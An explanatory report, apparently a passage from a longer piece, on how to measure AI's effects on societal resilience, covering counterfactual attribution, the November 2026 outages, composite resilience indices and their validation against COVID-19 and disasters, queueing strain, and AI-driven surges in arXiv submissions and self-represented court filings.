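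Nothing comparable exists for society. Economists simulate economies, but they estimate many of the relationships in their models from past behavior, which may change once AI is widespread. No known scientific law predicts how many caseworkers a legislature will keep after it buys claims software, or how far the public's trust in news will fall. A simulation of a country without AI would mostly reflect its builders' assumptions. Researchers can still calculate 1 − P0/P1 for a society, but they have to guess P0. If the risk of some failure is 8% today, guesses of 3% and 7% for P0 would put AI's share of that risk at 62.5% and 12.5%, respectively.

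### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email and workplace tools, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency's classified internal network. Many people suspected AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had been rolling out since the summer.

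The air traffic failure had several interacting causes. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that technicians in Arkansas had tried to install a router in October and failed. On November 13 they forced the installation through on a fiber optic line that had a flaw. The resulting flood of network messages made radar and communications unreliable at 17 control centers, and the agency stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. The contractor blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and said it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. President Trump blamed the age of the whole system. All of these factors may have been necessary for the failure, so assigning a percentage to each would make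 little sense. Neither the agency's account nor the contractor's involves AI.

The NSA outage may be connected to AI. In October, AI agents helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites depend on. Associated Press' *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) describes governments and companies working through the night on updates, and the FBI advising operators to take sites offline if they could not update them immediately. When the NSA's network failed on November 17, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up properly after PHP patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reported the same explanation from multiple sources. But Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote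 that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw involved.

The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI caused that week's outages. A newspaper, citing three unnamed people, reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress this. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relayed the report without verifying it. The claim fits poorly with what Microsoft and the FAA said about their own failures. Still, the pressure to patch is real. Stanciuc notes that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

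Even if AI did lead to the NSA outage, its net effect depends on what would have happened without AI. Some of the PHP flaws were more than a decade old and might have stayed hidden for years. In that case, AI caused a few days of disruption that the NSA would have avoided. But a hostile government might instead have found the flaws first and used them to steal data, in which case AI prevented something much worse.

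The outages are also shocks, so more of them wouldn't by itself mean that society had become less resilient. The patching load may be better evidence. If engineers spend most of their time installing urgent fixes, society loses a buffer because fewer engineers are free to respond when something else breaks.

### Weaker claims that are still possible

Even when the exact size of AI's effect can't be estimated, it may be possible to estimate a range. In the example of the towns, suppose good evidence suggests that without AI their scores would have changed by between a 2-point fall and a 1-point rise. The exposed towns lost 6 points, so AI lowered their scores by 4 to 7 points. That estimate is imprecise but rules out zero, so the debate can turn to whether the range assumed for the towns without AI is right. Bounds don't always rule out zero. When Yin and Ogut corrected their exposure measures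 for the mix of occupations among each product's users, the estimated effect on employment shrank by 42% for Microsoft Copilot and remained distinguishable from zero, but for Claude it shrank by 93% and no longer was.

Sometimes an analyst can establish the direction of an effect but not its size. If AI harms the towns exposed to it and the harm spreads to neighboring towns, comparing the two groups understates the damage, so a finding of harm still stands. But spillovers can also make a comparison overstate the harm, as when a hospital without AI hires nurses whom an automated hospital has let go. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that spillovers can bias the measured difference in either direction, even in a randomized experiment. An analyst therefore needs to know what kind of spillover to expect before claiming to know the direction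 of the effect.

The other option is to trace the cause step by step, as accident investigators do. For the NSA outage, investigators would ask whether AI found the flaw, whether the alert led to the patch, whether the patch stopped the systems from restarting, and whether the agency would otherwise have had time to test it. If every answer is yes, AI contributed to that outage. This method doesn't measure how much of a national decline AI caused, and it leaves out the attacks that patching prevented. But it doesn't require a similar society without AI for comparison, and it can be quick. Clayton cited the patching on the day of the outage, and the FAA's head publicly explained the router failure 18 days after it happened.

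Tracing works less well for slow losses. If a newsroom shrinks from twelve reporters to five over six years, there is no single failure to investigate.

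## Composite indices of fragility and resilience

If a loss is too slow to trace step by step, an alternative is to score the whole society with a composite index every year or two and see whether the score falls. Researchers have built such indices for epidemics, political collapse and natural disasters. In *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016) cite a United Nations review that counted 27 indices for disasters alone. They point out that index makers rarely check their scores against what happened in disasters.

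### How to build an index

Developers of a composite index first choose indicators, usually from data that others already collect. The Baseline Resilience Index for Communities, which scores counties in the southeastern United States, uses 36 indicators, and the Resilience Capacity Index, which scores American metropolitan areas, uses 12. Census data are cheap and published regularly, but they contain more information about people's circumstances than about their preparations. On average, only 12% of the variables in a disaster index measure action to prepare for disasters or limit the damage, according to *A comparative analysis of disaster risk vulnerability and resilience composite indicators*.

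The next step is to put the indicators on a common scale, because hospital beds and unemployment rates come in different units. One popular method sets the lowest country at 0 and the highest at 1. Suppose the lowest country has 1 hospital bed per thousand people and the highest has 13. A country with 4 beds then scores (4 − 1)/(13 − 1), or 0.25. If the highest country cuts its beds to 9, the score of the country with 4 beds rises to 0.375, although its own number of beds hasn't changed.

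Relative scaling can hide a decline that affects every country. If every country lost a tenth of its hospital beds, rescaling the new figures would produce the same scores as before. The other popular method, which counts how many standard deviations a country is from the average, would also miss the loss. This is a serious weakness in an index meant to detect erosion from AI, which is reaching most countries at about the same time. A fixed scale, such as beds per thousand people measured against a target, would show the loss, but the index's makers would have to justify the target.

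The last two steps are to choose weights and combine the scores. Suppose country A scores 9 out of 10 for health care, 9 for public finances and 2 for reliable news, while country B scores 6, 7 and 7.

| Method | Country A (9, 9, 2) | Country B (6, 7, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Arithmetic mean, half the weight on health care | 7.3 | 6.5 |
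| Arithmetic mean, half the weight on news | 5.5 | 6.8 |

The two countries can tie, or either can rank higher, depending on how their scores are combined. An arithmetic mean lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the product of the three scores, penalizes a very low score much more heavily. The geometric mean is probably the better guide to a bank run that starts with a false rumor, since country A's excellent hospitals would not stop it. But no single method suits every shock, because different shocks test different buffers.

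Index makers can at least recalculate their rankings with other reasonable choices and publish the differences. Only 19% of the disaster indices in the review came with such an analysis, and only one of those was comprehensive.

### Three kinds of validity

An index has content validity if its indicators cover all the important parts of what it is meant to measure. A hospital index that counted beds but not nurses would lack it. An index has construct validity if its scores relate to other measures and events as theory predicts. For example, two indices of the same property should broadly agree, and a benefits office's score should fall after it loses half its caseworkers.

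Criterion validity means that an index's scores match some outcome outside the index, such as deaths in an epidemic. This is the most convincing kind of evidence, but researchers can get it for a resilience index only when a shock occurs. COVID-19 was an unusually good test because it reached nearly every country within a few months, just after researchers had scored countries on their readiness for an epidemic.

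### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using 140 questions about their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability. The average score was about 40. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported that the United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom came second.

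Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the index scores with COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so countries rated as better prepared had done slightly worse, the opposite of what a useful index would show. Age was a much better predictor. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher, and once Haider's team took age and other factors into account, the index no longer predicted death rates.

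The Joint External Evaluation, a World Health Organization assessment of similar capacities, did no better in the same test. Yet the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82. Close agreement between two indices is therefore weak evidence that either predicts what will happen in a crisis.

The result surprised researchers because the index had done better on older data. PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, had found that the proportion of deaths due to communicable disease fell by 4.8% for each 10-point rise in the score. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* that the puzzle was largely an artifact, because highly developed countries had older populations and earlier epidemics, and official counts misclassified many COVID-19 deaths. A country with few laboratories will miss many COVID-19 deaths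 and so appear to have coped well.

The date of the test also mattered, and analysts working a year apart could have reached opposite conclusions about the same index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's makers would have hoped for.

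*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) made the most thorough attempt to correct the early studies. It used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times, so that COVID-19 deaths a country failed to diagnose would still count. To adjust for age, it applied American COVID-19 death rates for each age group to every other country's population, then divided the country's excess deaths by the result. A country with 15,000 excess deaths, where the American rates would have produced 10,000, had a ratio of 1.5.

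Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. The link remained after an adjustment for national income. This supports the index, though a correlation of −0.39 means the scores account for only about 15% of the variation between countries.

The parts of the index that best predicted deaths were mostly about how well a country works in general. Among the six categories, the strongest correlation with deaths, −0.59, was for the "risk environment", which covers factors such as political stability, infrastructure and inequality. Government effectiveness alone had a correlation of −0.60. By contrast, a country's emergency response operations had almost no correlation with its deaths, and its record of rehearsing its plans had no statistically significant correlation.

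The result also depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. When Ledesma's team replaced their main source with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared, and only the risk environment still predicted deaths. They argue that these alternatives rely more heavily on reported deaths, which is a fair objection but doesn't settle which estimates are right. According to the GHS Index website, the research team included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's makers.

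*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the problem of uncounted deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But among advanced economies alone, and among emerging economies alone, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. Smaller groups make any link harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparedness is useless. It does suggest that the index mostly separates richer, better-run countries from the rest, and is a poor guide to which of two similar countries will cope better.

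The United States is the GHS Index's best-known failure. It had the highest preparedness score of any country but ranked only 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted deaths in Ledesma's data. The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied that ranking first had never meant being ready. The country ranked 175th for access to health care and scored zero for public confidence in government. This is a reasonable defense of the underlying data, but also a good reason to ignore the overall score.

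All these studies compare countries with one another. None tested whether a fall in one country's score means that country will cope worse than before, which anyone measuring a loss of resilience needs to know.

### Storms and uprisings

Natural disasters are more frequent than pandemics, so they allow more tests of these indices. Bakkensen and colleagues tested five American indices, three of resilience and two of social vulnerability, against property losses, deaths and disaster declarations in southeastern counties. Four of the five explained property losses in the expected direction, three explained deaths, and two explained disaster declarations.

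The indices draw on similar data, so these differences come largely from which indicators their makers chose and how they combined them. A county official who wanted to save lives could easily choose an index that is good only at predicting damage to buildings. The test also leaves out recovery, which is half of what resilience means. It counts losses and deaths, but a county that lost a thousand houses and rebuilt them in a year may be more resilient than one that lost five hundred and never rebuilt.

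Political indices have a harder task, because revolutions cannot be forecast the way weather can. The Fund for Peace, an American research organization, scores countries each year on twelve indicators of social, economic and political pressure. It now calls the result the Fragile States Index, but in 2011 the name was the Failed States Index. *The Failed States Index 2011* (Fund for Peace, 2011) used data from 2010, so it gives a good picture of the Arab world just before the uprisings of 2011.

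The index correctly placed Yemen (13th), Egypt (45th) and Syria (joint 48th) in the worst third of 177 countries, with 1 as the worst. But it ranked Tunisia, where the uprisings began, 108th, safer than India, Mexico or Turkey, so a government using it as a warning system would have had little reason to focus on Tunisia. Libya, which was about to have a civil war, tied with Malaysia at 111th, and Bahrain tied with Bulgaria at 129th.

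Changes in the scores were not much more helpful. In the previous year's edition, Syria had moved from the "in danger" group to the milder "borderline" group, according to al-bab's *Failed States Index* (2010). Tunisia's score worsened sharply in the 2011 edition, but its protests had begun in December 2010, so the data already included the start of the uprising.

Haken (2013), who helped produce the index, argues that before the Arab Spring "the trends were there to be seen," since the region's scores for human rights and for grievances between groups had been steadily worsening. He does not claim that the index could have predicted the uprisings. The trends may have been visible, but picking out the two relevant indicators from twelve is much easier after the event, and his argument would be stronger if the index's makers had named them in 2009.

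A defender of the index could also say that it measures the weakness of states, and that a regime can fall while the state survives. This is a good defence in the case of Tunisia, where ministries and courts kept working after the president fled, but not in the case of Libya.

### When experts do the scoring

Many indices depend partly on expert judgment, because things like the independence of a court are hard to count. This makes change hard to track, since a falling score could mean that the country has got worse or that the experts have become more pessimistic.

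Political scientists disagree about whether democracy has declined around the world. Many believe it has, and much of the evidence comes from expert ratings such as those of V-Dem, a large project based in Sweden. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at indicators that need less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, but could not rule out a real decline that only human judgment can detect.

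V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of democracy and often require judgment too. For example, a count of elections would miss the damage done by a leader who harasses journalists and packs the courts but still holds elections. They were also unconvinced that growing pessimism among the experts explains the trend.

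Both sides have a point, and the same dispute would arise over any expert-scored index of AI's effects. Experts who often read about deepfakes might lower their scores for a country's information system even if its citizens were as well informed as ever. A count of newspapers would avoid this bias but could miss a real loss of trust. Asking the experts to rate the same invented country every year would be a useful check, because any fall in its rating would reflect a change in the experts.

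### Indices made for AI

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply this approach to AI. It sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers resources that help immediately after a shock, such as emergency teams and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures to reduce the risk, such as training more cybersecurity workers.

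Their prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks that use advanced AI. They tested it on Australia with public data and did not attempt an overall score. Some of the proxies were rough. They used the number of software developers on GitHub to represent the supply of cybersecurity professionals, and one entry in their results is a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave Australia's plans for chemical and biological incidents after comparing them with a NATO standard.

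The biggest difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per thousand people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but nobody knows how many beds would be enough to cope with a biological attack. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined an ideal level of resilience or scored other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia was doing well. Many of their sources were rankings, which only show how a country compares with others, so a badly protected country can rank highly if most others are badly protected too. One ranking placed Australia in the world's top tier for cybersecurity, while a government report found that only 15% of Australian government entities had met the required security practices in 2024.

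The health figures came largely from the Global Health Security Index, so doubts about whether those scores predict anything also apply to the framework. Its firmest conclusions were that Australia might benefit from better stockpiles, more screening and training for chemical and biological threats, and stronger government cybersecurity. These suggestions are sensible, but an experienced official could probably have made them without the framework.

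The larger limitation is that the framework, like the OpenAI Foundation's definition of AI resilience, treats AI as a source of shocks. It assesses whether a country could withstand an AI-assisted attack. Later versions are meant to cover the possibility that people come to rely on AI too much and lose their skills. Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework is a "point-in-time assessment" of something that keeps changing.

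In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) shifted the framework's focus to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for their users. They devised 16 indicators of how a company strengthens or weakens society's resilience. One of them, the reach of a company's agents into government and other critical work, comes closer to measuring dependence on AI than anything in the Australian trial.

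The indicators were tried on 21 public Microsoft documents, using 142 relevant passages kept from a search for 306 keywords. Coverage was strongest where resilience fits the company's product strategy, as with security tools and systems for verifying an AI agent's identity. It was weaker on obligations to shut agents down in an emergency, compensate people who are harmed and disclose incidents.

The pattern is plausible, since companies have obvious reasons to write more about products than about liabilities. But the method measures what Microsoft discloses, and a company could improve its profile just by writing better disclosures. Simons and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to test whether independent coders would agree on the passages and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Until someone does that, the indicators have some content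 validity but no demonstrated criterion validity.

### AI readiness rankings

Governments pay more attention to another set of scores, which rank countries by AI readiness. These rankings disagree so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five of them and found an average correlation of 0.47. Adding two newer rankings lowered the average to 0.33. Estonia's best and worst ranks were 30 places apart, and India's were 61 apart.

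Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the rankings cover different countries and years and define readiness differently. The ranking from the consultancy Oxford Insights concerns whether a government could use AI in public services, while Stanford's emphasizes research. But even when Levy Yeyati compared only the parts that measure innovation and research, the average correlation was just 0.58.

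Even if AI readiness indices agreed with one another, they would not measure resilience. The International Monetary Fund's index comes closest, because it covers whether workers and safety nets could adjust to disruption. Others give higher scores for rapid adoption, which may help growth but could leave a country more dependent on AI.

Levy Yeyati also warns that governments "invest for the index," for instance by publishing a glossy AI strategy because having one raises their ranking. This can ruin an indicator over time. If a resilience index counted written emergency plans, governments would write more of them, and their scores would rise whether or not anyone could carry out the plans.

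### An index that repeats its questions

The best existing model for tracking erosion is Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Resilience Index*, which is unrelated to AI. It scores resilience at four levels, from the individual to the whole society, and has used the same method on data from 2021, 2023 and 2025. The latest round drew on 143,459 interviews in 140 countries and territories, according to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 methodology* (2026).

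Some of its questions ask about buffers directly. One asks how long a household could cover its basic needs from savings and things it could sell if it lost all its income. An answer of "three months" means the same thing in 2021 as in 2025, whatever happens in other countries. Other questions measure beliefs, such as whether people think they could protect their families in a disaster. Those answers are harder to interpret, because someone who has just been through a flood may be better prepared than before but less confident.

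The index can detect decline. Its 2024 edition recorded falls in New Zealand's community and societal resilience, while the individual and household scores held steady (Scoop, 2024). The foundation linked the falls to disasters, and the number of New Zealanders who had experienced one in the previous five years had doubled since 2021. That explanation is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it. ChatGPT was also released between the two rounds of interviews, so someone who wanted to blame AI could cite the same scores.

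To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to combine repeated scores with a measure of how much each place had come to depend on AI, and estimate how the scores would have changed without AI. None of the indices described here does this. Even if one did, a poll every two years could easily miss the start of a rapid decline. Backlogs and staffing figures, which many institutions record every month, would show it sooner.

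## Records of strain on institutions

An institution's monthly records show different aspects of strain depending on whether they measure load, capacity, reserve or performance. Load is the work that arrives, such as new claims at a benefits office. Capacity is the most work the office can do in a given time without lowering its standards. Reserve is capacity minus load. Performance is the service the public gets, meaning how long a claim takes and whether the decision is right.

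A court's count of new lawsuits measures load, and the time it takes to close a case measures performance. The number of judges measures capacity only roughly, since a judge with three good clerks gets through more cases than a judge with none. The jump in Microsoft's monthly security fixes also measures load, but it doesn't show how many engineers were free to install them.

Few institutions publish their spare capacity, which is the figure most needed to measure resilience. An analyst could estimate it by taking the workload from the busiest month in which the institution kept up without overtime or less careful decisions, then subtracting the current workload.

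### Why waiting times stay steady

Suppose an office can clear 100 cases a day, handling them one at a time. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. The office's reserve is 100 minus the average number of cases that arrive each day. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, a case spends an average of 1/reserve days in the office, including the time staff spend working on it.

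| Arrivals per day | Reserve | Average time in the office | If 10 more cases arrive each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.05 days | Average time rises to 0.1 days |
| 95 | 5 | 0.2 days | Backlog grows by 5 cases a day |
| 99 | 1 | 1 day | Backlog grows by 9 cases a day |

When arrivals rise from 80 to 95 a day, the office loses three-quarters of its reserve, but the average case takes only 0.15 days longer. That is a little over an hour of an eight-hour working day, so hardly anyone would complain. If arrivals then rise by another four a day, the average case takes a further 0.8 days.

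Offices with less spare capacity take longer to recover from a shock. Suppose three offices can each handle 100 cases a day, and a recession brings each of them 10 extra cases a day for 60 working days. The office that normally receives 80 cases a day barely slows down. The office that receives 95 builds up a backlog of 300 cases, which takes another 60 working days to clear after the recession. The office that receives 99 builds up a backlog of 540 and can clear only one of those cases a day, so it needs more than two years.

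Waiting times also cannot show why the reserve shrank. If the first office still gets 80 cases a day but loses staff until it can clear only 85, its average time rises to 0.2 days, the same as if arrivals had risen to 95 with full staffing. Unlike the staff in the model, real staff may skip checks under pressure, which keeps waiting times flat while decisions get worse.

### arXiv rations submissions

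The best-documented surge in workload is at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review and volunteer moderators screen submissions. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. If the earlier growth rate had continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, roughly 15,700 fewer than it did.

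AI tools probably account for a good part of that excess, and Boboris names them as one of its drivers. But a trend line can't separate their effect from that of other causes. 闻乐 (2026) reported that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while those in the other categories roughly doubled. AI researchers may have been the quickest to use AI for writing, but their field has also been growing fast.

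Submissions to arXiv in September generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 for every 100 papers. arXiv complained of thin papers and of "salami papers," which each report one slice of a single study. From October 1 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improved its moderation. Rejected papers count toward the limit, because they take up moderators' time too.

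Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October despite the author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted that members of a large team could get around the cap by taking turns submitting, since it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. One month is too short to judge the policy, because submissions in October might have been even higher without it.

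Earlier measures had already shifted some of the work. The Decoder reported that arXiv would rely more on outside peer review to filter survey and position papers in computer science. This helps arXiv's moderators but gives reviewers elsewhere more work, so when strain falls at one institution, it may only have moved to another. In July 2026, CERN Courier (2026) described a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Before the rule can be applied, someone has to find "incontrovertible evidence," such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist.

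These figures mostly measure load. Judging arXiv's resilience also requires data on how many hours its moderators work and how many bad papers get past them. The cap does suggest that arXiv had almost no spare moderating capacity, because a service that exists to share research quickly would be unlikely to ration submissions otherwise. The cap also makes submission counts since October a poor comparison with earlier ones, because they now depend on arXiv's rules as well as on how much researchers want to post.

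### Courts cannot turn cases away

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions, many of them written with AI, and temporarily stopped accepting stories. An employer with too many applications can also close a vacancy early. American federal courts can't stop accepting cases in this way, and only Congress can add permanent judgeships. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) argues that this makes the courts a good place to look for strain.

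Excluding cases brought by prisoners, an average of 23,210 new federal civil cases a year involved people without lawyers from 2005 to 2022. In the 2025 fiscal year, 41,490 did. Their share of all non-prisoner federal civil cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million filings and found a similar increase. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it, and the rate climbed steadily.

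By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were also generating 38% more docket entries per case, such as motions, responses and orders, in their first 180 days than the average before AI. The total number of these entries per court had risen 158%. Yet the share of these cases that courts closed within 180 days stayed in its normal pre-pandemic range.

An official who monitored only case length would have seen no strain. The courts may have had enough reserve to absorb the work, as in the queue example. Judges may also have been giving each motion less time, or using software to get through it faster. The official could not have told from case length which of these was happening.

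The evidence that AI contributed to the rise in self-representation is circumstantial but fairly good. The rise was largest in simple types of case, such as consumer credit disputes, where much of the work is writing a clear complaint, and very small in complex ones, such as patent disputes. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the number in every year before AI, which makes a local cause unlikely. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to the tools at once, leaving no comparison group.

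Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes for the rise in self-represented litigation. One is growing household debt, which leads to lawsuits against people who fall behind and cannot afford lawyers. But these people are defendants, and almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. The number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell. The response also argues that federal agencies stopped bringing many consumer and civil rights cases in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves. This could help explain the large rise that year, but not the rise in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

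The paper's best objection is that the baseline was not stable. On its reading of Shah and Levy's data, self-represented filings grew by 42% between 2008 and 2012, when chatbots could not have been the cause. Shah and Levy describe the two decades that include those years as stable. If filings could rise that much without AI, the recent rise is less remarkable than it looks, though it has gone further than the earlier one.

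Other courts report increases that are harder to attribute to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 proceedings involving self-represented people to judges in the 2025–26 fiscal year, up from 477 a year earlier. The court's figures do not link the rise to AI. In Colorado, a federal magistrate judge expected civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) attributes the expected increase partly to AI-assisted lawsuits and partly to a wave of immigration petitions.

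American state courts, which handle most of the country's civil cases, received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022. A court researcher quoted in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* said administrators did not know for certain whether AI was leading to more cases. AI probably wasn't the main cause of the 2023 increase, since only 1% of that year's federal complaints in Shah and Levy's sample contained AI-written text.

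### Estimating how much text AI wrote

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram, a commercial program that looks for signs of AI writing. It flagged 18% of the complaints from early 2026, but only one of the 800 from before AI tools were widely available.

Old documents are useful because people almost certainly wrote them, so every flag is a false alarm. An analyst who knows the false alarm rate can correct the estimate:

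true AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI-written documents that the program flags. Suppose it flags 20% of this year's complaints and 2% of the old ones. If the detection rate is 80%, the true share of AI-written complaints this year is 0.18/0.78, or about 23%. If it is only 50%, the true share is 0.18/0.48, or about 38%.

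Old documents can't be used to measure the detection rate, which may be low when people edit a chatbot's text. The Georgetown response cites a study in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. It also notes that detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers. If AI has brought more of them into court, a false alarm rate measured on old complaints will understate the rate for new ones.

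Cohen-Sasson scored legal complaints on three features of writing style and used complaints from before ChatGPT to set a threshold for signs of AI drafting. After subtracting the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that exceeded the threshold, Cohen-Sasson estimated that 13.9% of later complaints showed such signs. The estimate covers two broad types of case and excludes complaints on standard court forms. It adjusts for false alarms but not for AI writing that the method missed.

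Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how a Stanford team calibrated detectors of AI-written text on court filings from before ChatGPT and on filings in which judges had found invented citations. AI had almost certainly helped to write the second group. Calibration was needed because a single detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. After calibration, the team estimated that AI had helped to write more than a third of the 2026 complaints it examined in Santa Clara County, California. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) adds that the finding also holds for San Francisco and excludes debt collection cases.

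The Stanford estimate is probably too low, because people who file invented citations are unusually careless, and someone who checks and rewrites a chatbot's draft may leave fewer traces.

Court cases involving invented citations can also be tracked separately, with much less doubt about AI's role. The researcher Damien Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 such cases worldwide by April 2026, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The count includes only errors that a court noticed, so it would rise if judges started checking more carefully.

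A rate measures strain on institutions better than a count does. The news site ChatAI describes a study in *The Lancet* that checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references. It found them in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. If any of these papers passed peer review, the reviewers missed the invented references, so the rate also measures how well peer review performs.

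Even a perfect estimate of the share of text written by AI would not measure how much load AI has added. It would include complaints written with a chatbot by people who would have sued anyway. It would also miss new cases from people who learned from a chatbot that they had a claim, then filled in a court form by hand.

### More strain or more useful work?

A larger load on an institution may be beneficial. If people with valid claims who could never afford a lawyer can now sue without one, the court is hearing more of the cases it should hear. Similarly, an increase in arXiv papers may include more discoveries.

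So far the evidence from courts is mixed. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints flagged for AI drafting, compared with 53.6% of the others, and that the flagged complaints were no more likely to win. Levy says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that self-represented people still very rarely win. The Georgetown response cites signs of improvement in Shah and Levy's results, with somewhat fewer losses and more settlements than before ChatGPT.

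Comparing these rates misses part of the benefit. Suppose 100 people sue who would not have done so without AI, and the court dismisses 61 of their cases. The other 39 people have got further than they otherwise would have. But the court has to deal with all 100 cases, so access to justice and strain on the courts can increase together.

AI may also raise an institution's capacity. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that one federal judge and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on. According to *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026), more than 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once. The 60% figure is weak evidence of extra capacity, because a judge who used AI once counts as much as one who uses it for every case.

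Better records could settle much of this. arXiv could find out whether the extra submissions are useful by asking experienced moderators each year to rate a random sample mixed with papers from 2019, without telling them the dates. If submissions double and the share that meets the standard stays the same, the amount of useful work has doubled too.

To find out whether capacity has grown, a court or benefits office could record staff hours per case and have someone independently recheck a random sample of decisions. If hours fall and errors don't rise, capacity has probably grown, but if errors do rise, staff are probably taking less care. If neither changes while the caseload grows and staffing stays the same, the institution is using up its spare capacity. The institution should also record how many cases staff can clear when the software is down.

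### When companies report no harm

Companies listed in Britain must describe their main risks every year, though they don't publish their reserves either. Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used these descriptions in *The AI Risk Observatory* to track how companies respond to AI. They searched 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies for AI-related terms, then had a language model classify the passages. In a test on 474 passages that a person had labeled, the model found 97% of the mentions of AI risk, and 82% of its risk labels were correct.

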